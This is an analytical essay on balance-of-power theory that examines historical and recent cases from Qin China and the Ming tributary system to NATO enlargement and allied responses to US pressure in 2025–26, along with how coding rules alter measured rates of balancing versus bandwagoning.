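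Qi Haixia's comparison isolates the effect of diplomacy better than a comparison between China and Europe does, because the three states faced many of the same rivals. But Hui's explanation also includes diplomacy, and neither diplomacy nor military and fiscal strength is likely to have been enough alone. Qin lost to coalitions in 296 and 247 and recovered each time. A state with a weaker army or treasury might not have recovered. If Qin's opponents had not been divided, it might have faced such coalitions much more often.

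### China and its neighbours

The states around China seldom tried to combine against it under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties, though they had longer to do so than Qin's rivals had. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute missions that acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank. In return, their rulers got gifts, formal recognition and opportunities to trade, and they mostly governed their own countries. Japan took part for some of the Ming period and then stayed out.

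In his chapter on East Asia in Kaufman and colleagues' book, David Kang argued that China's neighbours accepted this hierarchy because China was much stronger than they were, trade with it was valuable, and Chinese ideas about rank and good government had influenced their own institutions. A weaker state has less reason to look for allies against a stronger one if it regards the stronger state's leadership as normal and expects to keep its own autonomy.

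China's restraint also mattered. According to an Oxford University Press article, Chinese rulers, with a few exceptions, did not try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan. One exception came in 1407, when the Ming occupied Vietnam. The Vietnamese fought for two decades to expel the Chinese army and then resumed sending tribute. Their willingness to accept a lower rank but not annexation suggests that their response depended on what China wanted from them.

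The case is therefore better evidence against Waltz's theory than against Walt's. The war of 1592–1598 fits Walt's balance-of-threat theory especially well. Japan's ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, invaded Korea with more than 150,000 men and meant to go on to China. Korea fought beside troops from Ming China, the strongest state in the region, because Japan, a weaker state, was attacking it.

It is harder to tell whether the neighbours believed in the hierarchy. Vietnamese rulers called themselves emperors at home but used a lower title with China, so they may have taken part in the ceremonies partly to keep the peace. Korea accepted the supremacy of the Manchu Qing dynasty only after Manchu armies had invaded it in 1627 and 1636. Korea and Vietnam also lay at opposite ends of China and could have done little to help each other. A state that sees no useful ally might behave just like one that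 thinks its neighbour's leadership is legitimate.

Japan offers a partial test of these explanations. The sea protected it, and from the seventeenth century its government refused tributary rank but did not organise a coalition against China. A low level of threat explains this better than submission or belief in Chinese superiority. Relations on China's northern frontier were much more violent. Mongol forces captured a Ming emperor in 1449, and the Qing fought the Zunghars, another steppe people, for decades. The idea of an accepted hierarchy therefore fits China's settled neighbours in the east and south much better than the peoples of the steppe.

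### The dispute over the 2007 findings

In a 2009 comment, *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni challenged the project's verdict on the theory, and the project's researchers published a reply. How much the findings damage the theory depends on which of its claims we test. Kaufman and colleagues tested both its claim about outcomes, that hegemonies do not form, and its claim about behaviour.

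The evidence against the claim about outcomes is strong. Qin and Rome conquered their rivals, so a balance did not last, whatever the losers intended. The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Syrian kings combined at Qarqar, Chinese states formed repeated coalitions against Qin, and an alliance led by Sparta and Athens defeated Persia in 480–479 BCE. A monument at Delphi names only 31 of the several hundred Greek states as having fought the Persians, so even this successful alliance included only a minority of them.

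A defender can argue that threatened states balanced and lost, which saves the claim about behaviour but concedes that power did not end up balanced. Daniel Nexon explained the difference in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of their book and three others. He distinguished balance-of-power theory from theories of balancing, which concern what states do, and theories of power balances, which concern how power ends up distributed. In a post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, he concluded that only a weak version of balance-of-power theory could survive, and only if its defenders separated Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about the system as a whole.

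Europe may have stayed divided for reasons other than balancing. Hui noted that rulers could hire armies, borrow money and sell offices instead of building up their own administration, and that these methods gave them resources quickly but did less to strengthen the state. Kaufman and colleagues cited Dehio's argument that powers from outside the centre of Europe, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the balance. Newcomers do not always have this effect, as Rome's entry into the Greek world shows.

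### The states that left few records

Survivorship also distorts any count of ancient responses, because states absorbed early usually left fewer records than those that lasted. China had more than a hundred states early in the period Hui studied, but only seven major ones remained by its last century. We know much more about the diplomacy of those seven than about how the smaller states fell. Qin made the problem worse in 213 BCE by ordering other states' chronicles burned.

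The missing cases could change a count in either direction. Suppose 20 states face a conqueror. Eight balance and 12 hide or submit, so the true share of balancers is 40 per cent. If records survive for all eight balancers but only four of the others, a historian will find that 67 per cent balanced. If the conqueror destroyed most of the balancers, records might survive for only two of them and all 12 of the others, and the figure would be 14 per cent.

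Conquerors' records have a different bias. Much of what we know about Assyria's opponents comes from royal inscriptions meant to glorify the king. A king had reason to mention a large enemy coalition, which made his victory more impressive, and to list the rulers who paid him tribute. He had little reason to record an alliance that deterred him from attacking or a distant state that kept out of his way. The inscriptions may exaggerate both open resistance and submission, and leave out successful deterrence and hiding.

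Missing records may also distort the count of whole systems. If one state unified a region before writing was common there, historians may never learn that the region once had several independent states, and so miss a case of hegemony. But large empires leave more monuments and archives than groups of small states do, so some long-lasting balances may be missing too. The finding that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common is therefore only a rough estimate. Cases such as Rome and Qin still show that lasting domination was possible.

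## Responses to American, Chinese and Russian power since 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States lost its only rival of comparable strength. Political scientists call a system with a single leading power unipolar. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), Waltz and other realists argued through the 1990s that unipolarity would not last because other great powers would soon emerge to challenge the United States.

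### The coalition that did not form

By 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47 per cent of the world's military spending, according to T.V. Paul's *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005). Yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia had neither raised their defence spending significantly nor formed a military coalition. If states oppose concentrated power as such, they had more reason to do so then than at any other time in the modern record. Brooks and Wohlforth noted in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005) that American power was so extreme that Waltz's theory clearly predicted balancing against it.

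Defenders of the theory could argue that balancing needs more time. Christopher Layne wrote in 1993 that it might take fifty years for others to balance the United States, which made his prediction very hard to refute in the meantime. He made a better argument later, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, where he objected that critics had confused the absence of new great powers with the absence of balancing behaviour. Borland and Corland could likewise try to balance Arland and fail. But this argument still needs evidence that the major powers were trying to balance the United States.

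One explanation is that the United States was too strong to balance. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that its lead made unipolarity durable and peaceful. The United States accounted for 47 per cent of world military spending, so nearly all other states would have to combine to match it, and those states included its allies Britain, Germany and Japan. Paul doubted this explanation because he thought a coalition needs only to reach a rough equilibrium in the nuclear age, and he saw no reason why China and Russia together would fall short of that.

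Another explanation is that most states had little to fear. Lieber and Alexander (2005) argued in *Waiting for Balancing* that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups. Paul gave three reasons why the major powers did not expect conquest: several had nuclear weapons, the United States had not given material support to separatists in China, India or Russia, and nationalism had made foreign occupations very hard to sustain. The United States was also an offshore naval power, and great powers had seldom combined against such states.

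The states that Washington did threaten offer a partial test of whether American strength alone discouraged resistance. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme. Both responses look like internal balancing, and they favour the explanation based on threat, because strength alone should have made the weakest targets give way first. Libya, however, gave up its weapons programmes in 2003.

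### Soft balancing over Kosovo and Iraq

A third answer is that states did oppose the United States, but by nonmilitary means. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, defined soft balancing as the use of international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military superiority. He thought the major powers had already begun soft balancing, and warned that continued unilateral American wars could lead them to hard balancing through arms and alliances.

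Paul expected other states to use soft balancing when the leading state acts in ways that worry them but do not endanger their sovereignty, supplies economic and security benefits that nobody else can replace, and cannot easily retaliate because their opposition is indirect or non-military.

Paul's earlier example was Kosovo, where NATO bombed Yugoslavia in March 1999 to stop Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians. Russia and China feared the war would set a precedent for intervention in Chechnya or Xinjiang. They kept the United Nations Security Council from approving it, but their own resolution to halt the bombing lost by twelve votes to three. Russia also suspended its cooperation with NATO and held military exercises with four former Soviet republics. Most European states sided with NATO because they considered the Serbian government the greater danger. Russia then helped persuade that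 government to accept terms, and Paul thought Russia's efforts had influenced the settlement even though they did not prevent the war.

Opposition to the invasion of Iraq was broader. France, Germany and Russia declared on 5 March 2003 that they would not let a UN Security Council resolution authorising force pass, and China took the same position the next day. Opponents of the war had also held up NATO's plans to help defend Turkey, though they later relented. The United States invaded without the Council's approval, and many potential allies withheld troops.

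Brooks and Wohlforth did not dispute these events, but objected that advocates of soft balancing had ignored four ordinary reasons for opposing the United States: economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They proposed to judge a policy by whether it was likely to constrain American power and by what a government would give up to pursue it.

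By that standard, Germany and Turkey were poor examples. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was trailing in the polls in 2002 and needed left-wing voters who opposed the war. Turkey's government supported a deal to let American troops through, but the measure fell three votes short in parliament because of 19 abstentions. Russia had a stake in Iraqi oil, including a development contract worth about $12 billion, and Iraq owed it some $8 billion. Russia continued to work with Washington on intelligence and arms control throughout the crisis.

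France is the hardest case for the critics, because President Jacques Chirac openly linked his position to his wish for a "multipolar world". Brooks and Wohlforth replied that his main concern was that an occupation would worsen terrorism, and that any country with a veto would want important decisions to go through the Security Council. That is plausible, but a government that wants a say over when the United States uses force is also trying to limit American power. The two motives overlap too much to distinguish using the record.

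The two sides also defined balancing differently. Pape counted actions that frustrated an American policy. Brooks and Wohlforth required an action that the state would not have taken against a weaker country and that could reasonably be expected to make the state safer from American power. The Iraq case is a clear example of joint diplomatic opposition but weak evidence of balancing. France and Germany did not go on to form the alliance against the United States that Pape had feared, and France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009.

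Later research has applied the idea of soft balancing far more widely. Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, acknowledged that even its supporters disagree about what counts. They distinguished it from everyday friction by requiring a concerted effort to blunt or delegitimise a threatening policy. A much older campaign, described by Friedman and Long (2015) in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, meets that test well. Between 1898 and 1936, Latin American states tried to end frequent American interventions by creating international rules against them. Friedman and Long credited this campaign with a major shift in American policy from the 1930s into the 1950s. It was also transcending, in Schroeder's terms, since it sought to remove the threat through law.

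### China, Russia and their partners

The strongest example of hard balancing against the United States is China, which has built the world's largest navy by number of ships and greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal. This can be classified as internal balancing with fairly high confidence, although some of the same forces also serve China's claims against its neighbours. Analysts disagree about how far China has closed the gap with the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth have continued to call the world unipolar, while unipolarity is "an artifact of the past" according to a Cato Institute commentary.

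Joint balancing is harder to establish. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001, but Brooks and Wohlforth pointed out that it contained no mutual defence clause and that neither country had accepted serious harm to its relations with Washington for the other's sake. They argued that Russia sold arms to China to support its own collapsing defence industry. Some of this is out of date. The two governments announced a partnership with "no limits" in February 2022, and Chinese trade and components have since helped Russia keep fighting in Ukraine.

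North Korea went further, signing a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024 and sending troops to fight beside the Russians that autumn. But when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, neither Russia nor China came to Iran's defence. These states help one another against the United States and its partners, so to some extent they are balancing jointly. Their alignment is much looser than NATO, and each state has so far decided for itself which risks to share.

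### Hedging in Southeast Asia

Most Southeast Asian governments have avoided siding with either the United States or China. Researchers look for this hedging in arms purchases, military exercises, access to bases, defence agreements, trade and diplomatic statements. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who studied Malaysia and Singapore, looks for policies that offset one another, such as closer economic ties with China alongside military cooperation that would be useful if China became hostile. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in 2015 that trade alone should not count as hedging, because almost every state wants to trade with both powers. They look for deliberate ambiguity about which power a state would support on security.

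Vietnam qualifies on either definition. It has a long border with China, fought a war against it in 1979 and disputes its claims in the South China Sea. In 2014, Chinese law enforcement vessels rammed Vietnamese ships during a dispute over an oil rig (Zhang 2019). Vietnam did not seek an alliance in response, and its 2019 defence white paper ruled out military alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another.

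Within those limits, Vietnam has moved closer to both the United States and China. An American aircraft carrier visited Da Nang in 2018, and in September 2023 Vietnam raised the United States to its highest diplomatic rank, which China already held. Three months later it received President Xi Jinping and agreed to join China's "community with a shared future". China is Vietnam's largest trading partner, and the United States is its largest export market.

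Vietnam's diplomacy can therefore be classified with high confidence as hedging. Its military policy is less even-handed and includes internal balancing against China. Vietnam bought six Russian submarines after 2009 and has greatly enlarged its outposts in the Spratly Islands since 2021, and China is the only plausible target of both.

The Philippines has been less consistent. China restricted imports of Philippine bananas in 2012 after the Philippines arrested Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal. President Rodrigo Duterte, who took office in 2016, sought Chinese investment and threatened to end military agreements with the United States. Paul and colleagues cite Renato Cruz de Castro's view that the Philippines under Duterte was soft balancing against China, partly through a security partnership with Japan, while "hedging on its alliance with the U.S." Duterte's successor, Ferdinand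 Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023, which can be classified with high confidence as external balancing. The threat from China had grown by then, but the change of president also mattered, because Duterte had faced much the same dispute.

### Shelter for small states

Shelter theory, developed mainly by the Icelandic political scientist Baldur Thorhallsson, holds that small states are vulnerable because they have few soldiers and diplomats and their economies depend heavily on trade. They therefore need a larger state or an institution to reduce their risks before a crisis, help them through it and assist their recovery. Alliance theories concentrate on military threats, but shelter can also be economic or social, and a small state may want it even when no enemy threatens it.

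Iceland is the main example used for shelter theory. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, note that Britain and the United States gave it generous economic and diplomatic benefits in the Second World War and the Cold War because of its location, though it contributed very little military strength in return. The benefits shrank as its strategic value fell. American forces left in 2006, and when Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, it had to turn to the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours for loans. Iceland very likely sought shelter, but it is an unusual basis for a general theory because it has no army and a valuable location.

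Thorhallsson and Steinsson also discuss David Lake's broader argument that small states accept a dominant state's authority in return for order. Lake's example was the Dominican Republic, which he thought gave up autonomy to the United States for security and economic benefits. But American troops occupied the country from 1916 to 1924 and landed again in 1965, so it is hard to tell how willingly it gave up that autonomy. Other Latin American governments were campaigning against such interventions at the time.

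A protector may also fail to help. Armenia relied on Russia for protection through a treaty organisation with a mutual defence clause. When Azerbaijan attacked Armenian territory in September 2022, Armenia asked the organisation for help but received no troops. It froze its participation in early 2024 and sought closer ties with the European Union and the United States. Such failures are probably not typical, since research cited by Thorhallsson and Steinsson found that allies usually keep their commitments. Armenia's earlier policy was shelter-seeking, and its policy since then looks like hedging, because it still depends on Russian trade and energy.

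### Finland, Sweden and the states that stayed out

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 produced the clearest recent case of small states balancing. Finland and Sweden had cooperated with NATO since 1994 but stayed out even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They applied together on 18 May 2022. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, after Turkey and Hungary delayed its entry.

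Finland and Sweden's decision to join NATO fits Walt's theory better than Waltz's. Russia was not becoming stronger in 2022, and much of its army was tied down in Ukraine, but the invasion had given new evidence of what it was willing to do. Before the invasion only a minority of Finns favoured membership, but by May polls put support at about three quarters. The decision fits Reiter's theory less well, since Sweden's successful neutrality in the Second World War should have kept it out. His theory could explain the change only if Swedes had learned from Ukraine's experience, which is plausible but stretches his original claim.

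Both countries also wanted protection, including the American nuclear guarantee, so their accession was partly shelter-seeking. Balancing is still the better label, because they brought substantial forces. Finland can mobilise about 280,000 soldiers and shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia.

Other European states faced the same war and chose differently.

| State | Policy after February 2022 | Response it shows | Confidence |
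|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Sweden | Joined NATO | External balancing | High |
| Switzerland | Stayed neutral and adopted EU sanctions, but refused to let other countries pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine | Hiding, with some economic opposition | Moderate |
| Austria | Stayed neutral and applied sanctions, but bought Russian gas until late 2024 | Hiding | Moderate |
| Ireland | Stayed outside NATO, applied sanctions and sent Ukraine non-lethal aid | Hiding or buck-passing | Low |
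| Serbia | Voted to condemn the invasion at the United Nations but refused to impose sanctions | Hedging | High |
| Hungary under Viktor Orbán | Stayed in NATO, but kept buying Russian energy and obstructed aid to Ukraine | Hedging | Moderate |
| Belarus | Let Russian troops attack Ukraine from its territory | Bandwagoning or shelter-seeking | Low as to which |

Location explains much of the difference. Switzerland, Austria and Ireland are far from Russia, and a Russian army would have to defeat NATO members to reach them. All three could benefit from NATO's defences without joining, which makes it hard to tell whether Ireland was hiding or buck-passing. Belarus had less choice. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, had depended on Russian support since mass protests against him in 2020, so he was seeking protection from his own citizens as well as giving way to a stronger neighbour.

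### Allies under American pressure since 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and soon pressured America's allies. He spoke of making Canada the fifty-first state, demanded Greenland from Denmark and in April announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner. These demands gave allies a reason to fear the United States itself, whereas Paul and colleagues had written that American decline and retrenchment were making regional politics more important.

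Most European governments made some concessions to the United States. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national output by 2035, though Spain insisted it could meet its obligations with less. In July the European Union accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports and did not impose the retaliatory tariffs it had prepared. The tariff deal can be read with moderate confidence as shelter-seeking, because European governments still needed American help against Russia. But they also wanted to avoid a costly trade war, which would have been reason enough to settle.

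The increase in European defence spending is aimed mainly at Russia and is not balancing against the United States. Some of it is also insurance against American withdrawal. John Mearsheimer explained the growing independence of America's allies the same way in 2001. Defense Priorities (2024), an institute that favours a smaller American military role abroad, argued that American primacy discourages allies from providing for their own defence. The European response fits that claim, although Russia's invasion had already led many governments to spend more before Trump returned.

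Canada and India show more hedging. Canada retaliated against American tariffs in March 2025 but removed many of its own tariffs in September. In January 2026 it agreed to admit some Chinese electric cars at a lower tariff in return for better access for its farm exports, while staying in its military alliance with the United States. India faced a 50 per cent American tariff from August 2025. Days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years, but India kept negotiating with Washington. Confidence is only moderate in both cases because Brooks and Wohlforth's objection also applies here: a government that talks to China may simply want better terms from the United States.

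China resisted more strongly than any of these states. It matched American tariff increases in April 2025 and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that foreign manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. Other governments facing tariffs mostly negotiated separately, and no general coalition formed against the United States.

The dispute over Greenland came closest to joint resistance by allies. In January 2026 several European countries sent a few dozen soldiers there for a Danish-led exercise. Trump threatened eight of them with new tariffs, and the European Union discussed retaliation. Within days he ruled out using force and withdrew the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary general. This was a stronger case of soft balancing than the opposition over Iraq, because the Europeans were defending Denmark's position together and an ally's territory was at stake. It was not military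 balancing, because the force was far too small to stop an American landing and the governments that sent it presented the exercise as a contribution to NATO's security in the Arctic.

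## How coding rules change the share of balancing

Pape and his critics agreed about what France did over Iraq in 2003 but disagreed about whether it counted as balancing. Much of the dispute about earlier centuries is similar. Walt thought balancing was far more common than bandwagoning, while Schweller and Schroeder thought the opposite. They seldom disputed one another's facts, but they studied different decisions and classified them by different rules.

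### Five sets of rules

| Study | Set of cases | Type of state | Balancing | Bandwagoning | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walt (1987) | 86 decisions in 36 alliances, Middle East, 1955–1979 | Regional states and the two superpowers | Allying against the most threatening state | Allying with the most threatening state | Left out, because a neutral joins no alliance |
| Schweller (1994) | Episodes he chose, mainly from European wars since 1494 | States of every size, threatened or not | Paying a cost to protect what a state already has | Joining the stronger side, usually for gain | A separate response, which he called distancing |
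| Schroeder (1994) | Episodes he chose, Europe, 1648–1945 | States of every size | Resisting a threatening power by arms or alliance | Joining the stronger side for protection or reward | Hiding, which he found in every period |
| Levy and Thompson (2005) | Coalitions in Europe, 1495–1999 | Great powers only | Allying against the leading land power | Not part of the European test | Matters only if it leaves the leader unopposed |
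| Kaufman and colleagues (2007) | Eight case studies, mostly of ancient or non-European systems | States of every size | Acting, alone or with others, to check a power that might dominate the system | Allying with that power, even against a nearer enemy | Not balancing |

Savoy, a small state between France and Spanish-ruled Milan, shows how much the rules matter. It began the War of the Spanish Succession as an ally of Louis XIV and joined his enemies in 1703. Schweller counts this as bandwagoning, because Savoy hoped to gain land at Spain's expense. Walt's definition would probably make it balancing, because Savoy turned against a powerful neighbour that threatened it. The rule that Kaufman and colleagues used would probably also make it balancing, because France was the state most likely to dominate Europe. Levy and Thompson would not count Savoy, because it was not a great power.

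### Schweller's wider definition

Waltz used "bandwagoning" for joining the stronger coalition. Walt narrowed it to siding with the source of danger, and most other scholars followed him. In 1994 Schweller objected that this definition left out states that join a strong power because they want something. He thought balancing and bandwagoning were not really opposites, because states balance to avoid losing what they have and usually bandwagon to get more. Balancing takes a lot of resources, while states expect bandwagoning to take few. A state can also bandwagon without the external threat that balancing requires.

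If that is right, a study that looks only at threatened states will miss much of the bandwagoning. Every state in the two regions Walt studied faced an external threat throughout the period. In 1940, Japan gave up its neutral policy and joined the Axis after Germany's victories that May left the French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia exposed. A Japanese catchphrase of the day was "Don't miss the bus". Japan's move was not bandwagoning by Walt's definition, because Germany did not threaten Japan.

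Walt himself gave two motives for bandwagoning in his 1985 article: to avoid an attack and to share the spoils of victory. He illustrated the second with Mussolini's declaration of war in 1940 and the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945. Neither government was giving in to a threat, so both examples fall outside the definition he later used. Eric Labs drew the same boundary in his 1992 article on weak states, explicitly excluding bandwagoning for spoils.

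Vasquez objected that Schweller had changed the question. A strong state often threatens only some of the weaker ones, so a category that includes every state that sides with it is bound to be larger than Walt's, which includes only those it threatens. The objection is correct, but Walt had already changed Waltz's question, and Schweller's definition is closer to the original. It makes sense to count states that join out of greed when predicting how many will end up on an aggressor's side, but a test of whether fear leads to resistance should leave them out.

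Schweller's claim about frequency is weaker than his criticism of the definition. He wrote that he believed bandwagoning was more common than Walt and Waltz suggested, and he gave many examples, but he did not draw up a list of cases. In 1500 Ferdinand of Aragon joined Louis XII of France to take Naples from its king. In 1508 France, Spain and Austria combined to divide up Venice's territory. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV promised England £225,000 a year and bought the support of several German princes. These examples show that rewards can attract allies, but they do not show what share of states joined for rewards.

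Some of his categories are also too broad to use in a count. He used "piling on" for joining a side that is already sure to win, and included the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Saudi Arabia, which had an Iraqi army on its border, could just as well be called a balancer. He used "wave of the future" for joining whatever seems likely to prevail, and included the countries that gave up communism around 1989. Those countries were mostly choosing a form of government, and only some were also choosing an ally.

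Schweller proposed a theory called balance of interests. Let *x* be how much a state would sacrifice to gain what it wants, and *y* how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has. Its interest score is *x* − *y*. A state with a strongly negative score is satisfied and tends to balance against threats or leave that to other states. A state with a strongly positive score is a conqueror that others may follow.

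The score works less well in the middle of the scale. Schweller distinguished "lambs", weak states that will sacrifice little to defend themselves or to expand, from "jackals", which will sacrifice a lot to defend themselves and even more to expand. If a lamb has *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 and a jackal has *x* = 9 and *y* = 8, both score 1, although he expected them to behave differently. A researcher would have to record the two numbers separately and base them on evidence other than the state's choice of ally. Otherwise, the researcher would be explaining each choice by a motive inferred from that choice.

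### Ten decisions from 1939 to 1941

Applying each rule to the same cases makes its effect easier to see. The ten decisions in this table illustrate the problem but are not a sample, so the percentages below do not estimate how often states balanced.

| State | Decision | Initial code | Why another researcher might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Refused Italy's ultimatum | Balancing | It faced immediate invasion |
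| Turkey | Signed a treaty with Britain and France | Balancing | It did not fight when Italy entered the war |
| Italy | Joined Germany's war | Bandwagoning | Germany was not threatening it |
| Hungary | Joined the Tripartite Pact | Bandwagoning | It mainly wanted territory |
| Romania | Joined the Tripartite Pact | Bandwagoning | It wanted protection from the Soviet Union |
| Sweden | Stayed neutral | Hiding | It rearmed |
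| Switzerland | Stayed neutral | Hiding | It rearmed and mobilised |
| Belgium | Stayed neutral until attacked | Hiding | It rearmed |
| Denmark | Stayed neutral, then submitted | Hiding | Submission can count as giving in to a threat |
| Spain | Stayed out of the war | Hiding | It favoured the Axis and offered to join for a price |

From these codes we can get very different results:

| Rule | Balancing | Bandwagoning |
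|---|---|---|
| Count all ten decisions | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Count only states that took a side | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Count only those, and drop Italy as unthreatened | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Count all ten, with rearmament by Sweden, Switzerland and Belgium as internal balancing | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Count only states that took a side, drop Italy, and treat Romania as balancing against the Soviet Union | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
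| Count all ten, with Denmark and Spain as bandwagoning | 2 of 10 (20%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Different coding rules, applied to the same facts, give shares of balancing from 20 to 75 per cent. They also change whether balancing appears more common than bandwagoning. Leaving out the five neutrals doubles the share of balancing. A study that starts from a list of alliances, as Walt's did, leaves out neutrals.

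The rule about Italy is hard to apply consistently. If Italy is excluded because it acted for gain, Hungary probably should be too, which makes balancing 2 of the 3 remaining cases. But Hungary's motives were mixed, because it bordered Germany and had some reason to fear it. Romania is also hard to classify. Schweller thought it joined the Axis for protection from Russia, Hungary and Bulgaria, which could make it a balancer by Walt's reasoning about Turkey. Under Kaufman and colleagues' rule, however, it bandwagoned, because it sided with Germany, the power most likely to dominate Europe.

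Coding rearmament as balancing requires a threshold, because most European governments spent more on arms in the late 1930s and counting any increase would mean that almost every state balanced. A neutral state may also arm against whoever invades first rather than against the strongest power. Switzerland mobilised its army to defend itself, and that army would not have helped France. Counting that mobilisation as internal balancing is reasonable if the question is whether states resisted domination, but not if it is whether they helped one another.

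### Coercion, changes of side and the weight of each state

A rule about coercion can remove cases of either balancing or bandwagoning. If we leave out Greece because an ultimatum forced it to act, balancing falls to 1 of 9. Schweller wanted to leave out forced bandwagoning, which he called capitulation. Yet he counted Turkey's declaration of war in February 1945 as piling on, a form of bandwagoning, even though he wrote that the Allies had coerced it. They had decided to exclude any country that had not joined the war by 1 March from the founding conference of the United Nations.

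Turkey also shows how changes of side complicate the count. A researcher who records only its 1939 treaty with Britain and France has one case of balancing, but adding its 1941 treaty with Germany and its late declaration of war makes one case each of balancing, hedging and bandwagoning. Counting every change gives more weight to states that switch often, and many of them switch near the end of a war, when the winner is obvious. If researchers count only first choices, they leave out those late switches.

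The share of balancing also depends on when coders consider a war decided. Schweller put Austria among the states that turned on Napoleon just when his defeat seemed certain. That description fits Bavaria in October 1813 better than Austria, which had entered the war in August, when Napoleon was still dangerous.

France before the Second World War is a harder case because scholars have given it three different labels. Christensen and Snyder treated it as buck-passing. Walt argued that the democracies resisted vigorously after March 1939, which would make France a slow balancer. Schweller found that argument convincing, yet he also listed France among the weak states that decided to bandwagon with Hitler in the 1930s. That label is hard to defend because France declared war on Germany in 1939, though it might fit the government formed after France's defeat.

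Every state in the ten-decision example counts equally, so Denmark matters as much as Italy. If Italy, the only great power on the list, had a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, balancing would fall from 20 to 11 per cent of the total weight of 19, and bandwagoning would rise from 30 to 63 per cent. If Britain were then added as a balancer, also with a weight of 10, balancing would rise to 12 of 29, or 41 per cent, compared with 3 of 11, or 27 per cent, without weights. Weighted figures are better for judging whether an aggressor will meet enough resistance to stop it, and unweighted ones for judging how a typical government behaves. With so few great powers, though, a weighted figure can depend almost entirely on one or two of them.

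### Threats that the record leaves out

All these rules cover only threats that became serious enough for historians to notice. If a strong state expects its neighbours to combine against it, it may never threaten them, and then there is no coalition to count even though deterrence worked.

Suppose a strong state considers expanding on 100 occasions, and its neighbours would combine against it on 60 of them. It judges their intentions correctly nine times out of ten and expands only if it expects no coalition. It therefore expands on 36 of the 40 occasions when no coalition would form and, by mistake, on 6 of the 60 when one would. Historians who count only these 42 expansions conclude that states balanced 14 per cent of the time, although the neighbours were ready to balance on 60 per cent of all occasions.

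This could mean that Schroeder and others have underestimated how willing states are to balance. But a defender of Waltz cannot count every peaceful decade as a success for deterrence, since a strong state may leave its neighbours alone because it is content with what it has. Schweller explained the calm after 1815 this way, arguing that all the great powers had accepted the settlement. To show that deterrence worked, a historian needs evidence that a government considered an attack and dropped it because it expected resistance. Germany's decision not to invade through the Netherlands in 1914 is a possible example, because Bollt credits the Dutch army with influencing it. Such evidence is rare, since governments do not always record why they decided against something.

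Choosing only cases of severe threat may push the share of balancing the other way. Schweller borrowed the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's comparison of a state in grave danger to a person in a burning house, who will run for the exit whatever his character. Schweller thought the states in Walt's cases were under this kind of pressure, and that a harder test would be whether a state balances before anyone threatens it directly. The second point is persuasive, but the comparison doesn't tell us how a state will try to escape danger, and many small states in the world wars sought neutrality.

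### Vasquez's charge and the replies

In his 1997 article, Vasquez argued that realists had protected their theory by changing it whenever the evidence went against it. He took his standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that a single contrary result cannot refute a theory because its defenders can always add an assumption that explains the result. Lakatos considered a series of revisions progressive if it predicted something new and later tests supported the prediction, and degenerating if it only explained away the evidence that prompted it.

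Vasquez thought the research on balancing was degenerating. Walt presented balance of threat as a refinement of Waltz's theory, Schweller presented bandwagoning as a return to an older and truer realism, and Christensen and Snyder explained why states sometimes did neither. Vasquez compared this to a one-sided bet, because realists could now cite almost any response to a threat as support for some version of realism.

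He found a similar problem in the defence that balancing often fails when there are several great powers. When there are only two, neither has another great power to ally with. Together, these points leave almost no situation in which we could expect great powers to routinely ally against a threat. This is one of his best arguments because it applies to Waltz's own prediction and not only to realism as a school.

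He was less fair to Walt, whose balance-of-threat theory was more than a new label. It included claims that went beyond the evidence Walt had based it on, and Walt tested them on new cases in 1988. The test was not independent, because Walt coded the cases himself.

In *Evaluating Theories*, one of several replies in the same issue of the journal, Waltz (1997) accused Vasquez of distorting Lakatos. He argued that facts and theories depend on each other, that theories should ultimately be judged by how well they explain rather than predict, and that test results are "always problematic". The ten decisions partly support him, since coders must decide which state threatened Romania before they can say that it "bandwagoned". But test results too uncertain to refute his theory would also be too uncertain to establish that states usually balance.

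Waltz (1996) also defended his theory in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* by distinguishing a theory of the international system from a theory of what governments do. On this view, counting individual decisions doesn't test his theory. That would be a good defence if he had predicted only that balances form, but in 1979 he also wrote that the system induces states to balance and not to bandwagon, which is a claim about what states do, at least in the aggregate.

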